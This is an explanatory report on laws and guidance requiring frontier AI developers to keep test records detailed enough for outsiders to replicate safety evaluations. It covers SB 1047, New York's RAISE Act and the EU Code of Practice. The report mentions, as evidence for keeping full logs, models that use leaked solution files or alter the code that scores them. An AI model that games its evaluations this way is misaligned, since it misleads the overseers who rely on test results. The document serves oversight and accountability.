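# Record-keeping duties that would let outsiders replicate frontier AI safety tests

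## What a safety test record is and what replication means

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a pathogen. The laws and bills on the subject mostly concern frontier models, which California and New York define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer normally runs many of the tests itself, decides which to describe, and publishes its account in a document called a system card. Outsiders who doubt that account have little to check it against. Some legislators have therefore tried to make developers record their tests in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". That wording appeared in California's SB 1047, which never became law, and in New York's RAISE Act until an amendment removed it in March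 2026. How much such a duty would achieve depends on what records a test produces and what is needed to replicate it.

### The parts of a test

In an invented example, a developer has promised to add safeguards before release if its new model can solve half of a set of 100 hacking tasks. In each task the model must break into a mock server and bring back a string of text hidden there. A model on its own only produces text, so engineers wrap it in software called a harness, which gives it instructions, passes its commands to a computer, feeds back the results, and stops it after a fixed time or number of tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). One attempt at one task is a run. A grader then decides whether the run succeeded. For these tasks the grader is a short program that compares the string the model returned with the hidden one, but for answers in prose it may be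 a person or another model. The model solves 41 tasks, and the developer reports a score of 41% in the system card, below the 50% threshold.

The card leaves out that this was the fourth round of testing. In the first, the harness kept crashing and the model solved 22 tasks. Engineers repaired it and got 35. They then rewrote the instructions, doubled the token limit and got 57, which is over the threshold. When they read the transcripts (the full record of each run), they noticed that in some runs the model had found solution files left on the mock servers. They deleted the files, restored the original token limit and got 41.

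*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects published cases in which models found answers online, read solutions in a project's later history, or altered the code that scored them. It also lists faults that lower scores, such as missing tools and buggy graders. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, staff at CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describe using transcript-reading tools to find and fix cheating in their own tests.

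Kirgis and colleagues divide the record of a test run into inputs (the task, the instructions and the available tools), execution (each step the model took and its result) and outputs (the final answer and its grading). They want the record to include the grader's instructions and decision, since graders also make mistakes. They warn that it can be hard to work out exactly what the model saw, because the instructions come partly from the test, partly from the harness and partly from the company serving the model.

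Their own case study illustrates how much a bare score can hide. They read the transcripts of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, which tests a model as an airline's customer service agent, and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks: answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, ambiguous instructions, and errors in the database or the grading. When they dropped those tasks, the average chance of succeeding five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some rise was expected, because they built their criteria partly by looking at tasks that almost every model failed. The list of faults is stronger evidence, because they checked the faults by hand and another team had independently found most of them.

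Keeping this material is not technically difficult. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, writes a log of the settings and each input, output and score for every task it evaluates, even if an error or a user cuts the test short, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. Official advice goes further than this default. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, says average scores are not enough on their own. It asks testers to keep full logs along with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all the settings. The guide deals mainly with simpler question-and-answer tests, but suggests that much of its advice also applies to tests like the hacking one. This advice is voluntary and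 recent. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a similar draft early in 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

System cards contain much less than this. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) criticize developers' reports for frequently omitting basic details of method. One of their examples is the system card for OpenAI's o3 model, for which the company had turned a published multiple-choice test into an open-ended one. The change may well have improved the test, but outsiders cannot follow such a change unless the company documents it. Their checklist asks for details as basic as the number of test items, the exact model version, which safeguards were switched on, and how many times the developer ran the test.

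### Reconstruct, reproduce, replicate

*Reconstructing* a test means working out from the records what the testers did and found, without running anything again. In the hacking example, an investigator could count the third-round successes in which the model used a leaked solution file. If it used one in 16 of the 57, 41 genuine successes remain and the published figure looks fair. If it used one in only 3, 54 remain, the model was over the threshold, and the later fall to 41 came mostly from the smaller token limit. The second case is plausible, since Kirgis and colleagues cite work in which hacking agents kept improving as their token limits rose. A system card written to the usual standard would not let a reader tell which case occurred.

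*Reproducing* a result means recomputing it from the original outputs and analysis code. Anyone with the 100 stored scores can add them up and should get exactly 41. Regrading the stored answers with a string-matching program will also give the same scores each time, but a model used as the grader may score the same answer differently on a second run.

To *replicate* a test is to run it again by the same procedure and compare the new result with the old. This requires the tasks, the harness, the settings and the grader. It also requires the model itself, in the version and state the developer tested, which test records do not contain. McCaslin and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a highly detailed report may not be enough, because the model version, the harness or the test may be private.

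A replication will rarely return the same number, so the two parties need to know roughly how much difference to expect. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government's innovation department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival model's score of 87 doesn't prove that the rival is better. The same calculation for a score of 41 out of 100 gives an interval of roughly 32% to 51%, and the top of that range is past the developer's threshold.

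This interval describes how the score would vary across fresh sets of similar tasks. Measuring how much it would vary on the *same* 100 tasks requires more than one attempt at each. The International Network therefore recommends several attempts per item, and notes that a model's answers vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, for reasons such as how the provider batches requests. If an outside team reran the hacking test and got 51, it would need the repeat attempts and the exact settings to tell whether the different score came from noise, a difference in procedure, or a mistake.

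| Record | Usually in a system card? | Reconstruct | Reproduce | Replicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and answer key | A description, perhaps an example | Needed | Only to regrade | Needed |
| Harness code and settings | Some settings | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Transcripts | Excerpts at most | Needed | Only to regrade | For comparison |
| Score of each run | The total or average | Needed | Needed | For comparison |
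| Analysis code | Seldom | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Discarded runs, with reasons | Seldom | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |

The last row matters most for a law about replication. A developer could hand over everything needed to rerun round four, and an outsider could rerun it and get 41 again without learning that there had been a round three. An outsider with access to the model might happen to find the higher score by trying a larger token limit, but that would be a new experiment rather than a check on the old one.

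Fields use the terms reproducibility and replicability inconsistently. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report requested by the US Congress, defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data and code, and replicability as getting consistent results from studies that each collect their own data. By that definition, rerunning the hacking test is replication because it produces new data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body in computing, uses different definitions. Under its *Artifact Review and Badging*, an independent group reproduces a result if it uses the original team's materials, and replicates it only if it develops its own materials completely independently. Rerunning the developer's harness would then be reproduction. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* records that the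 association swapped the two terms in 2020. The statutory phrase requires that outsiders be able to replicate the *procedure*, which fits the Academies' sense better, but it does not guarantee that they will get the same result.

### Keeping, showing and publishing

Keeping records, giving access to them and publishing results are different things, and a law can require any one without the others, though debates about transparency tend to confuse them. A developer keeps a record when it stores every transcript on its own servers for five years, gives access when it gives a government institute a login, and publishes when it puts a result such as "41%" on its website. Stored transcripts don't help outsiders until somebody gains the right to see them, and that right is of little use if the developer deleted the transcripts after a month.

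Publishing everything would be enough for some tests, but for tests of dangerous abilities it creates two problems, both of which ISED's post discusses. The tasks and successful answers in a hacking or weapons test can amount to instructions. Public test questions also tend to end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they were trained on the questions. ISED therefore proposes different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations, and for the developer whose model is under test. One of its aims is replication by other testers "where feasible". McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent third party and print that party's statement in the report. Kirgis and colleagues want redacted transcripts and controlled access for independent testers. The outsiders able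 to replicate the tests that worry legislators most are therefore likely to be named institutions.

### Selective reporting

Selective reporting, or cherry-picking, means publishing some results and leaving out others because of what they show. On a test of dangerous abilities, unlike an ordinary benchmark, a low score is the flattering one, so a developer inclined to cherry-pick would drop the rounds in which its engineers got the model to perform best. McCaslin and colleagues describe a related practice, in which a developer reports only results from a model with its safeguards on, so that the model looks less dangerous than it would if someone bypassed them.

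This is hard to detect because the definition depends on the developer's reason for discarding a run, and competent testers discard runs routinely. The International Network's guide tells testers to start with small debugging runs and to alternate these with larger ones until the test works, so any honest developer will have results that it rightly never publishes. The 22 from the crash-ridden run is one of them. Whether the 57 is another depends on why the developer set it aside, and the sentence "the model solved 41 of 100 tasks" reads the same either way.

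Better published summaries help only up to a point. *EvalCards* (2025), another reporting framework, asks developers to state the benchmark, score, metric and prompting set-up for each ability they report, which tells readers a good deal about the published runs. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate project that gathers scattered results in one place, covers only what it can derive from the published record, and acknowledges that the missing results probably differ systematically from the ones it has. Collecting more summaries does not fix this, because the missing results were left out before any summary was written.

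A record of the discarded work, made at the time, would expose it. The International Network asks testers to note which settings they tried, which they dropped and why, and to tag each log as a debugging, development or final run. It also considers preregistration, or fixing the plan of the experiments before testing starts, best practice. These measures still depend on the good faith of whoever holds the files. A developer can tag a run as "debugging" after seeing the score. Inspect keeps a history, with author and reason, when someone changes a score through its editing function, but its logs are ordinary files that their owner can alter or delete. A legal duty to keep records would make deletion a breach, though still possible, whereas leaving the third round out of a system card may not be a breach.

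Any such regime therefore raises the questions of what the developer must keep, who may read it, and what happens if the published account departs from it. At present, corrections to published accounts are mostly voluntary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a changelog that changes one score from 70.7% to 70.6%. Six days after publication, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gained an explanation of which alignment tests the company had built after training the model. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 makes a more substantial correction. The company had written that it trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, when it had trained on a mixture that included the public test set. It also replaced a chart of scores on that test set with scores on a semi-private set that it had not trained on. Readers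 could not have discovered the training data error from the original card, and they know of it now because Anthropic chose to tell them.

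## The replication clause in California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act

The legislatures of California and New York have both passed bills requiring developers to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be replicated. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, copied SB 1047's record-keeping clause almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, but on 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the whole text and left out the clause. Because the clause was law only briefly, the best guide to what it would have required is its wording, read alongside the drafts and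 the surrounding provisions.

### Reading the clause

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, along with some fine-tuned versions of them. Before releasing one, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", broadly meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for instance through a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Section 22603(b)(2) required the developer to record, "as and when reasonably possible", "information on the specific tests and test results used in the assessment", according to the copy in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. The information had to provide "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing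 procedure". The developer had to keep it for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use, plus five years.

The qualifier "as and when reasonably possible" applies to making the record, not to keeping it. A developer could have used it to excuse a gap or delay in recording, but not a later deletion. It would excuse little in an automated test like the hacking example, because software such as UK AISI's Inspect writes the log while the test runs. It has more force when a biologist questions a model for an afternoon and forms a judgement, or when an outside group runs the test and won't share its questions. The qualifier also leaves unclear whether a note written weeks later is soon enough. That matters for discarded runs, because by then the engineers know which explanation suits the published score.

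The five years would have begun only when the developer withdrew the model. A developer that sold a model for three years would have had to keep the records for eight, and if it published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, the period might never have ended. The duty arose only when a developer was preparing to release or use a model, so a company that tested a model and then shelved it could have deleted the results, even alarming ones. The clause also covered only information about tests. Nothing in SB 1047 required a developer to store the weights of a withdrawn model, so during the final five years an outsider might have been able to reconstruct a test but had no model to rerun it on.

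How far the clause limits selective reporting depends mostly on the words "used in the assessment". The developer in the hacking example ran four rounds of testing, got a score of 57 in the third with a doubled token limit, and published the 41 from the fourth. On a narrow reading, it used only the fourth round, because its conclusion rests on that score, and could delete the rest. On a wider reading, it also used the third, because its engineers found the leaked solution files in those transcripts and knew about the 57 when they chose the final settings. SB 1047 directed courts to construe it liberally to serve its purposes, which favours the wider reading, but the drafters could easily have written "all tests conducted" and didn't, which favours the narrow one.

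The wider reading seems better for the third round but weak for the first, in which the harness crashed and nobody learned much about the model. A court would probably never have had to choose between the readings, because the developer would have decided alone and in private, and a dispute could begin only if somebody had heard about the missing round from another source.

The descriptions that system cards usually give would have fallen well short of "sufficient detail", but replicating a test does not require the transcripts of the original runs. A developer could have kept the 100 scores as its "test results", deleted the transcripts, and argued with some justification that a third party still had everything needed to repeat the procedure. An investigator would then have had no way to count how many of the successes came from leaked files. By choosing replication as their standard, the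 drafters left it unclear whether developers had to keep the transcripts, which investigators would need to reconstruct the original runs and expose a misleading score.

Under SB 1047, California's Government Operations Agency was to issue guidance on developers' duties by the start of 2027 and every year afterwards, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Developers would also have had to consider industry best practice and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In this way, advice like that of the International Network, which asks testers to keep full logs and note the settings they dropped, might have become the working definition of "sufficient".

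Finally, the clause set no consequence for a replication that produced a different result. A developer whose records let an outsider rerun the test and get 51 instead of 41 would still have complied.

### What New York changed

New York's clause was wider when Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the bill, A6453, on 5 March 2025. In the New York State Senate's copy of that version, the records had to cover the tests used in "any assessment of the frontier model". The version that both houses passed, A6453-B, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), narrowed this to any assessment "required by this section or the developer's safety and security protocol". The protocol was the developer's written plan for reducing the risk of critical harm. The threshold for critical harm was 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. The rest of the clause follows California's,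 except that developers had to keep the records for as long as the model was "deployed" plus five years.

SB 1047 concerned a single assessment before release, while New York's clause could also cover later ones that the developer's protocol called for. But the section of the signed RAISE Act that imposed the duties did not expressly require an assessment. The closest it came was a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk. The scope of the record-keeping duty therefore depended mostly on the developer's own protocol, which could be short.

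A New York developer could not have made its protocol as short as it liked, because the RAISE Act required the protocol to describe in detail how the developer tested for several dangers. One was that the model might become more dangerous when "executed with increased computational resources". The third round of the hacking example, which doubled the token limit, comes close to testing for that, so the developer would have had a hard time arguing that the round was not part of an assessment its protocol required.

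The signed act also prohibited developers from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about documents they produced under the section. SB 1047's equivalent covered only statements about the protocol. If the test records counted as documents produced under the section, deliberately leaving the third round out of them could have been a violation. A developer would probably have argued that "produced" means published or handed over, which would exclude files kept on its own servers. On either reading, the prohibition did not cover the system card, where cherry-picking would mislead the public, because the act did not require one.

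### Who could have read the records

Neither act gave the public or researchers any right to the records. The clause mentions "third parties" only to define how detailed the records had to be. They had to contain enough detail for an outsider who had them to replicate the test.

SB 1047's drafters spelled out access to records where they meant to grant it, but they added no such provision after the clause on test records. Companies that operate large computing clusters had to keep records of their customer checks for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request. Developers also had to give the Attorney General their unredacted protocol and audit report on request, and the bill exempted both documents from California's public records law.

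An auditor would have been the person most likely to read the test records. From 2026, SB 1047 would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with all of section 22603, which includes the record-keeping duty. The developer would have had to give the auditor access to "unredacted materials as necessary", and the auditor could hardly have judged whether the records would allow replication without reading them. The surest check would have been to rerun a test from the records, though the bill did not require this. The public would have seen a redacted version of the auditor's report.

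Developers would also have sent the Attorney General a yearly compliance statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement would have given the outcome of the risk assessment and described the materials the officer had reviewed. An investigator could not have used it to check a score, but could have used it to work out what to ask for.

New York's signed act gave outsiders less access. The Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services could ask to see the protocol, with redactions only where federal law required them. The act did not entitle them to the test records or require an auditor.

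A6453-B, the version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed, does not require an annual independent audit. A6453 as introduced did, and its requirement was closely modelled on California's. Published accounts disagree on this point. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, a critical commentary written while the bill awaited Hochul's decision, states that the act mandates annual independent safety reviews. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that a qualified third party would have to review developers' safety plans, and a June 2025 note in the National Law Review advised companies to start identifying auditors.

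The accounts that mention audits are probably based on the earlier draft. The Reason Foundation reports estimated fines of $5 million to $15 million per violation, which fits the introduced bill better than the signed act. The introduced bill capped fines at 5% and then 15% of what the developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models. It applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million, so the caps were $5 million and $15 million at that threshold. The signed act had flat maximums of $10 million and $30 million.

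Without a right of access, officials would have had to get the records through an investigation or a lawsuit. A state attorney general who investigates a company can usually subpoena its documents, and one who sues can demand them in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant material. Both acts left existing legal powers and remedies intact. New York's did not let private citizens sue for breaches of the act, but someone injured by a model could still have sued under ordinary liability law and requested the test records in discovery.

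These routes are slow and are available only when somebody already suspects a problem. Judges can also restrict what the parties do with trade secrets, so records produced in a lawsuit might never have reached researchers. A subpoena can obtain only records that still exist, and companies are generally free to delete documents on a routine schedule until they have reason to expect a lawsuit or an investigation. The clause would have removed that freedom for test records, which was probably its main practical value in New York.

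SB 1047 would also have protected employees and contractors who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that a developer was out of compliance with section 22603, which could have brought to light test runs that nobody outside the developer knew about. An engineer who knew that a round of testing was missing from the files could have reported it, and the Attorney General could then have decided whether the replication clause covered it. New York's bill as introduced also protected employees who reported dangers, but the signed act contained no such protection of its own.

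### Penalties for missing records

Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation, but only when the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Missing test records would rarely do any of that, so for a failure of record-keeping alone, the Attorney General would have had to rely mainly on a court order.

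In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could also have considered the "quality and rigor" of its investigation and documentation of risks. After an accident, the developer's test records would therefore have helped or hurt its defence, depending on how thorough they were.

New York's signed act attached its fines to any violation of the section that contained the clause. A developer that failed to keep test records could therefore have been fined up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, depending on severity, even if no one had been harmed. New York's design is better for this kind of duty because incomplete records do harm by hiding information, and an attorney general who must first prove an injury will seldom get to examine the records.

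| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | RAISE as introduced (March 2025) | RAISE as signed (December 2025) | RAISE as amended (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test records the developer must keep | Tests used in the assessment before release | Tests used in any assessment | Tests used in assessments that the act or the protocol required | None, apart from material redacted from published documents |
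| For how long | While available, plus five years | While deployed, plus five years | While deployed, plus five years | Five years |
| Outsider entitled to see test records | Auditor, as necessary | Auditor, as necessary | None | None |
| Annual independent audit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine for missing test records alone | None, unless harm or imminent danger followed | 5%, then 15%, of computing cost | $10 million, then $30 million | No such duty |
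| Duty to publish test results | No | No | No | Summaries |

### Objections and repeal

The RAISE Act passed the New York State Senate on 12 June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). The party-by-party figures in the post *rtfb the raise act* add up to 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. The post describes the act as "centrally a transparency bill".

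When Hochul signed the bill in December, she wrote in a memorandum that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She added that she had already agreed on changes with the legislature.

Her complaint was about the whole bill, but it applies well to the replication clause. The act did not define "sufficient detail" or identify the third parties. SB 1047 had named an agency to issue guidance on such points, but New York's act did not. A company facing a fine of up to $10 million could reasonably ask how much detail was enough.

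It is less clear why the legislature had to repeal the clause. The same bill gave a state office general power to write rules, which the office could have used to define the terms. According to DWT, the amendments met Hochul's concerns by aligning the act with California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which succeeded SB 1047 and has no such clause.

The act's supporters mostly defended its general purpose. When it passed, Andrew Gounardes, its Senate sponsor, compared it to seatbelts and airbags. That comparison supports requiring a safety plan but doesn't answer the complaint about vagueness. On the day of signing, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a release from his office, called the act a legislative win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms".

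The act's thresholds gave supporters a better answer to the complaint about burden. The act applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and ASIS International reported that it was designed to avoid chilling innovation among startups and academic researchers. For companies of that size, storing logs that their testing software already writes is a small expense, and noting why engineers dropped a run takes some staff time.

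Security is a more serious objection. A file complete enough for an outsider to rerun a test of a model's weapons capabilities would also interest people who want to build such weapons. Both acts required cybersecurity protections for the models, but neither set a rule for protecting the test records, which developers would have had to store for years.

Read literally, the original act, including its replication clause, was in force for eight days, from 19 to 26 March 2026. The signed act was to take effect on its ninetieth day as law, 19 March, but Hochul did not sign the amendment until 27 March. According to the New York State Senate's text of the amendment, S8828, one section took effect immediately and moved the original act's effective date to 1 January 2027, when the repeal and the new text also take effect. The gap hardly matters in practice, because the clause applied to developers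 about to deploy a model and so could only have affected a deployment in those eight days. The governor had also announced three months earlier that the text would change.

The RAISE Act exists in several versions that are easy to confuse. In April 2026, AGORA still listed the repealed text as enacted, and legal notes from 2025 that tell companies how to prepare for the act describe duties it no longer contains. The quickest way to tell the versions apart is by their terms and fines. The repealed act uses "safety and security protocol" and "critical harm", with fines of $10 million and $30 million. The law that applies from January 2027 uses "frontier AI framework" and "catastrophic risk", with fines of $1 million and $3 million.

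### What the amended act requires

From 1 January 2027, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that includes summaries of its risk assessments and their results. A system card can serve as the report. These duties follow SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

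The only remaining duty to keep records of this kind covers redactions. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a developer that redacts information from a published document to describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and to keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 53 has the same rule.

Suppose the developer in the hacking example publishes its score of 41 and redacts the names of the programs the model broke into. It must keep those names for five years. It does not have to keep the transcripts, the score on each task or anything about the third round, because these were never in the document and so were not redacted. A developer that writes a shorter summary will have less to redact, so it will have to keep less.

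In one respect, the amended act addresses cherry-picking more directly than the version Hochul signed in December, which did not require developers to publish any test results. The amended act requires summaries, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. If the model in the example had solved 54 tasks in the third round without help from the leaked files, and the developer knew this when it published 41, the developer would be at some risk of liability. But to prove the case, the Attorney General would need the third round's transcripts, which the developer may by then have lawfully deleted. The December version would have preserved at least some of this evidence, but it required no published score to compare it with.

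The penalties have the same gap. Section 1427 allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, less than one per cent of annual revenue for any company it covers. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework, but not for failing to keep redacted information. The Attorney General might argue that a document is not "compliant" if the developer can no longer show what it redacted, but the developer would answer that the document complied on the day it was published.

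The item about the developer's own framework is more promising. A company that promised in its framework to keep full test logs and then deleted them would risk a fine. Because the voluntary promise becomes binding, a cautious legal department has good reason to leave it out. A company that has already made the promise can withdraw it by publishing the change and a justification within thirty days.

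Legal advisers have their own reasons to recommend keeping records. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a compliance guide from late 2026, tells developers to build an "evidence file" of evaluations, approvals and support for their public statements. A company that follows this advice will be able to defend those statements, but the advice doesn't oblige it to keep evaluations that contradict them.

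### Whether the duty could return

The amended act leaves regulators one possible way to add requirements. Section 1429 lets the office that administers the act, part of New York's Department of Financial Services, adopt rules to implement it and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The section gives a non-exhaustive list of examples, such as having developers send their frameworks to the office. According to DWT, SB 53 gives California's agency no comparably broad power.

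The office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), could probably use this power to make developers report more about their tests: how many rounds they ran, which settings they tried, and why they set a result aside. A rule ordering them to keep their logs would be easier to challenge, because the section covers reporting and publication but not retention, and the same bill removed an express duty to retain test records. DIGIT could get much of the same effect through a reporting rule, since a developer cannot account for every round without keeping some record of each. If the rule required developers to send the account to the office, the existing fine for failing to transmit documents might also apply.

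Developers would worry about who else might see such filings. The act exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from New York's freedom-of-information law, but not other documents that DIGIT might demand. Test records held by the state would therefore have only the general law's protection for things like trade secrets.

DIGIT's early work has been on registration and filing. The National Law Review's guide, which describes the situation after the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, covers a registration portal and quarterly deadlines for summaries of the risks of internal use. The filing guidance it describes does not cover test records.

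New York has set up a body that could serve as the third party the clause leaves unnamed. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that Hochul has launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, a state-run testing programme at Binghamton University with more than 80 scientists and computing power from the state's Empire AI partnership. Hochul said the stakes were "too high to simply take AI companies at their word". According to The Paypers, the centre will evaluate AI systems independently and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks.

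Engadget notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which may be a weakness in the plan. The centre can devise its own tests for released models, but it can't rerun a developer's test because it has no right to the tasks, harness or settings behind the published score. It also has no way to learn about test rounds that the developer left out. The repealed clause would have ensured that much of this material existed, although the centre would still have needed a right to request it.

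A new bill could supply that right. Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced S10731 at the end of October 2026. It would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years, and state-licensed independent examiners would evaluate their safety practices and risk assessments (StateScoop, *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). A senior officer would have to certify the company's filings, and fines could reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones (PYMNTS, *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*).

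Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that regulators and the public depend on what companies choose to disclose and on employees who speak up, sometimes sacrificing their careers. He wants examiners with enough technical knowledge to test companies' claims "without companies being able to run circles around them". Illinois has already included independent audits in its SB 315.

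Any such law may also face a federal challenge, because President Trump has issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. DWT says the New York and California acts could be prime targets, and a more demanding act would presumably be a likelier one.

If S10731 passes without requiring developers to keep their test records, its examiners who investigate a model months after its release will see only the test rounds that the company chose to save.

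## European Union documentation rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation passed in 2024, requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to record how they tested them, including for safety. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Act has no equivalent of the American replication clause. The closest provision is in a voluntary code of practice, which most of the large American developers have signed.

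### What providers must write down

Every provider must draw up technical documentation covering the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 53*. Heavier duties apply to models "with systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models available. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, and to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to bring out harmful behaviour. Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the documentation. For models with systemic risk, the documentation must contain a "detailed description of the evaluation strategies, including evaluation results", according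 to the copy on a reference site run by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

An honest, detailed description of a test can still be useless for rerunning it. The developer in the hacking example could describe its 100 tasks, harness, grader and score of 41 without keeping a single task file or transcript.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, asks for more. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out what providers of models with systemic risk should record. The main document is a Model Report, which the provider gives to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it releases the model. A provider acting in good faith can send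 an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to send the full one. The provider may redact only what national security law requires.

The Model Report must contain "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". It must also describe the tasks, how the provider ran and scored the tests, and the elicitation techniques the provider used to get the best performance out of the model. The report must compare scores across model versions and evaluation settings. For each relevant evaluation, the provider must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, along with any transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can ask for more random samples later.

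Measure 10.1 also requires the provider to keep a detailed description of its evaluations, available to the AI Office on request, for at least ten years after release. For a model sold for three years, that is two years longer than SB 1047 would have required. If a model were still on sale after ten years, the Code's period would be over, but SB 1047 would have required the provider to keep its records until five years after sales ended.

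The provider must also keep track of the "key decisions" in its risk assessment, where an explanation for setting aside a round of testing would most naturally appear. The ten-year period comes earlier in the measure and does not clearly apply to these decisions. The provider need not keep them in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks, which could be years after it set the testing aside.

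The Code nonetheless restricts selective reporting much more than the American clause, which covered only the tests "used in the assessment". If the developer in the hacking example had signed the Code, it would struggle to leave the third round, with its doubled token limit and score of 57, out of its Model Report, because the result is relevant to the risk and the Code calls for scores across settings. An appendix also directs providers to minimise the risk of under-elicitation, for instance by adapting the computing power a model may use during a test, so the developer would have to justify returning to the lower limit. A provider could reasonably call the first round, in which the harness kept crashing, irrelevant. However, providers make that judgement themselves, and the AI Office will not see results they wrongly judge irrelevant.

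### Reproducible tests and incomplete files

An appendix on rigorous evaluation requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it is accurate in the test setting, and externally valid if it is a fair guide to behaviour elsewhere. Reproducibility is the ability to get consistent "results using the same input data, computational techniques, code, and model evaluation conditions".

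The Code's wording on "reproducibility" is close to the National Academies' definition, which concerns recomputing a result from existing data. When applied to a model, though, it describes running the test again, which the American clause called replication. The input data of a hacking test are the tasks, and the model's attempts do not exist until somebody runs it, so checking for consistent results under the same tasks, code and conditions requires new attempts.

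The Code's standard is higher in one respect, because repeating the procedure should also give a consistent result, while the clause required only that outsiders be able to repeat it. A provider that ran each task only once could not easily show that its results were consistent.

The Code applies this standard to the test, whereas the American clause applied it to the records. Under the Code's glossary, a provider may show reproducibility through peer review or a successful reproduction by an independent third party. It may also securely release "adequate amounts" of the evaluation data, code, documentation, environment and elicitation techniques to the AI Office, which would make up most of a replication file, or use publicly available interfaces, standards and tools. The glossary joins these examples with "and/or", so a provider could arguably rely on the public tools alone and never hand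 over the settings and instructions it added to them.

| Test material | What the Code requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and answer key | A description in the Model Report | The files themselves |
| Harness code and settings | A description of how the provider ran the test and elicited the model | The code |
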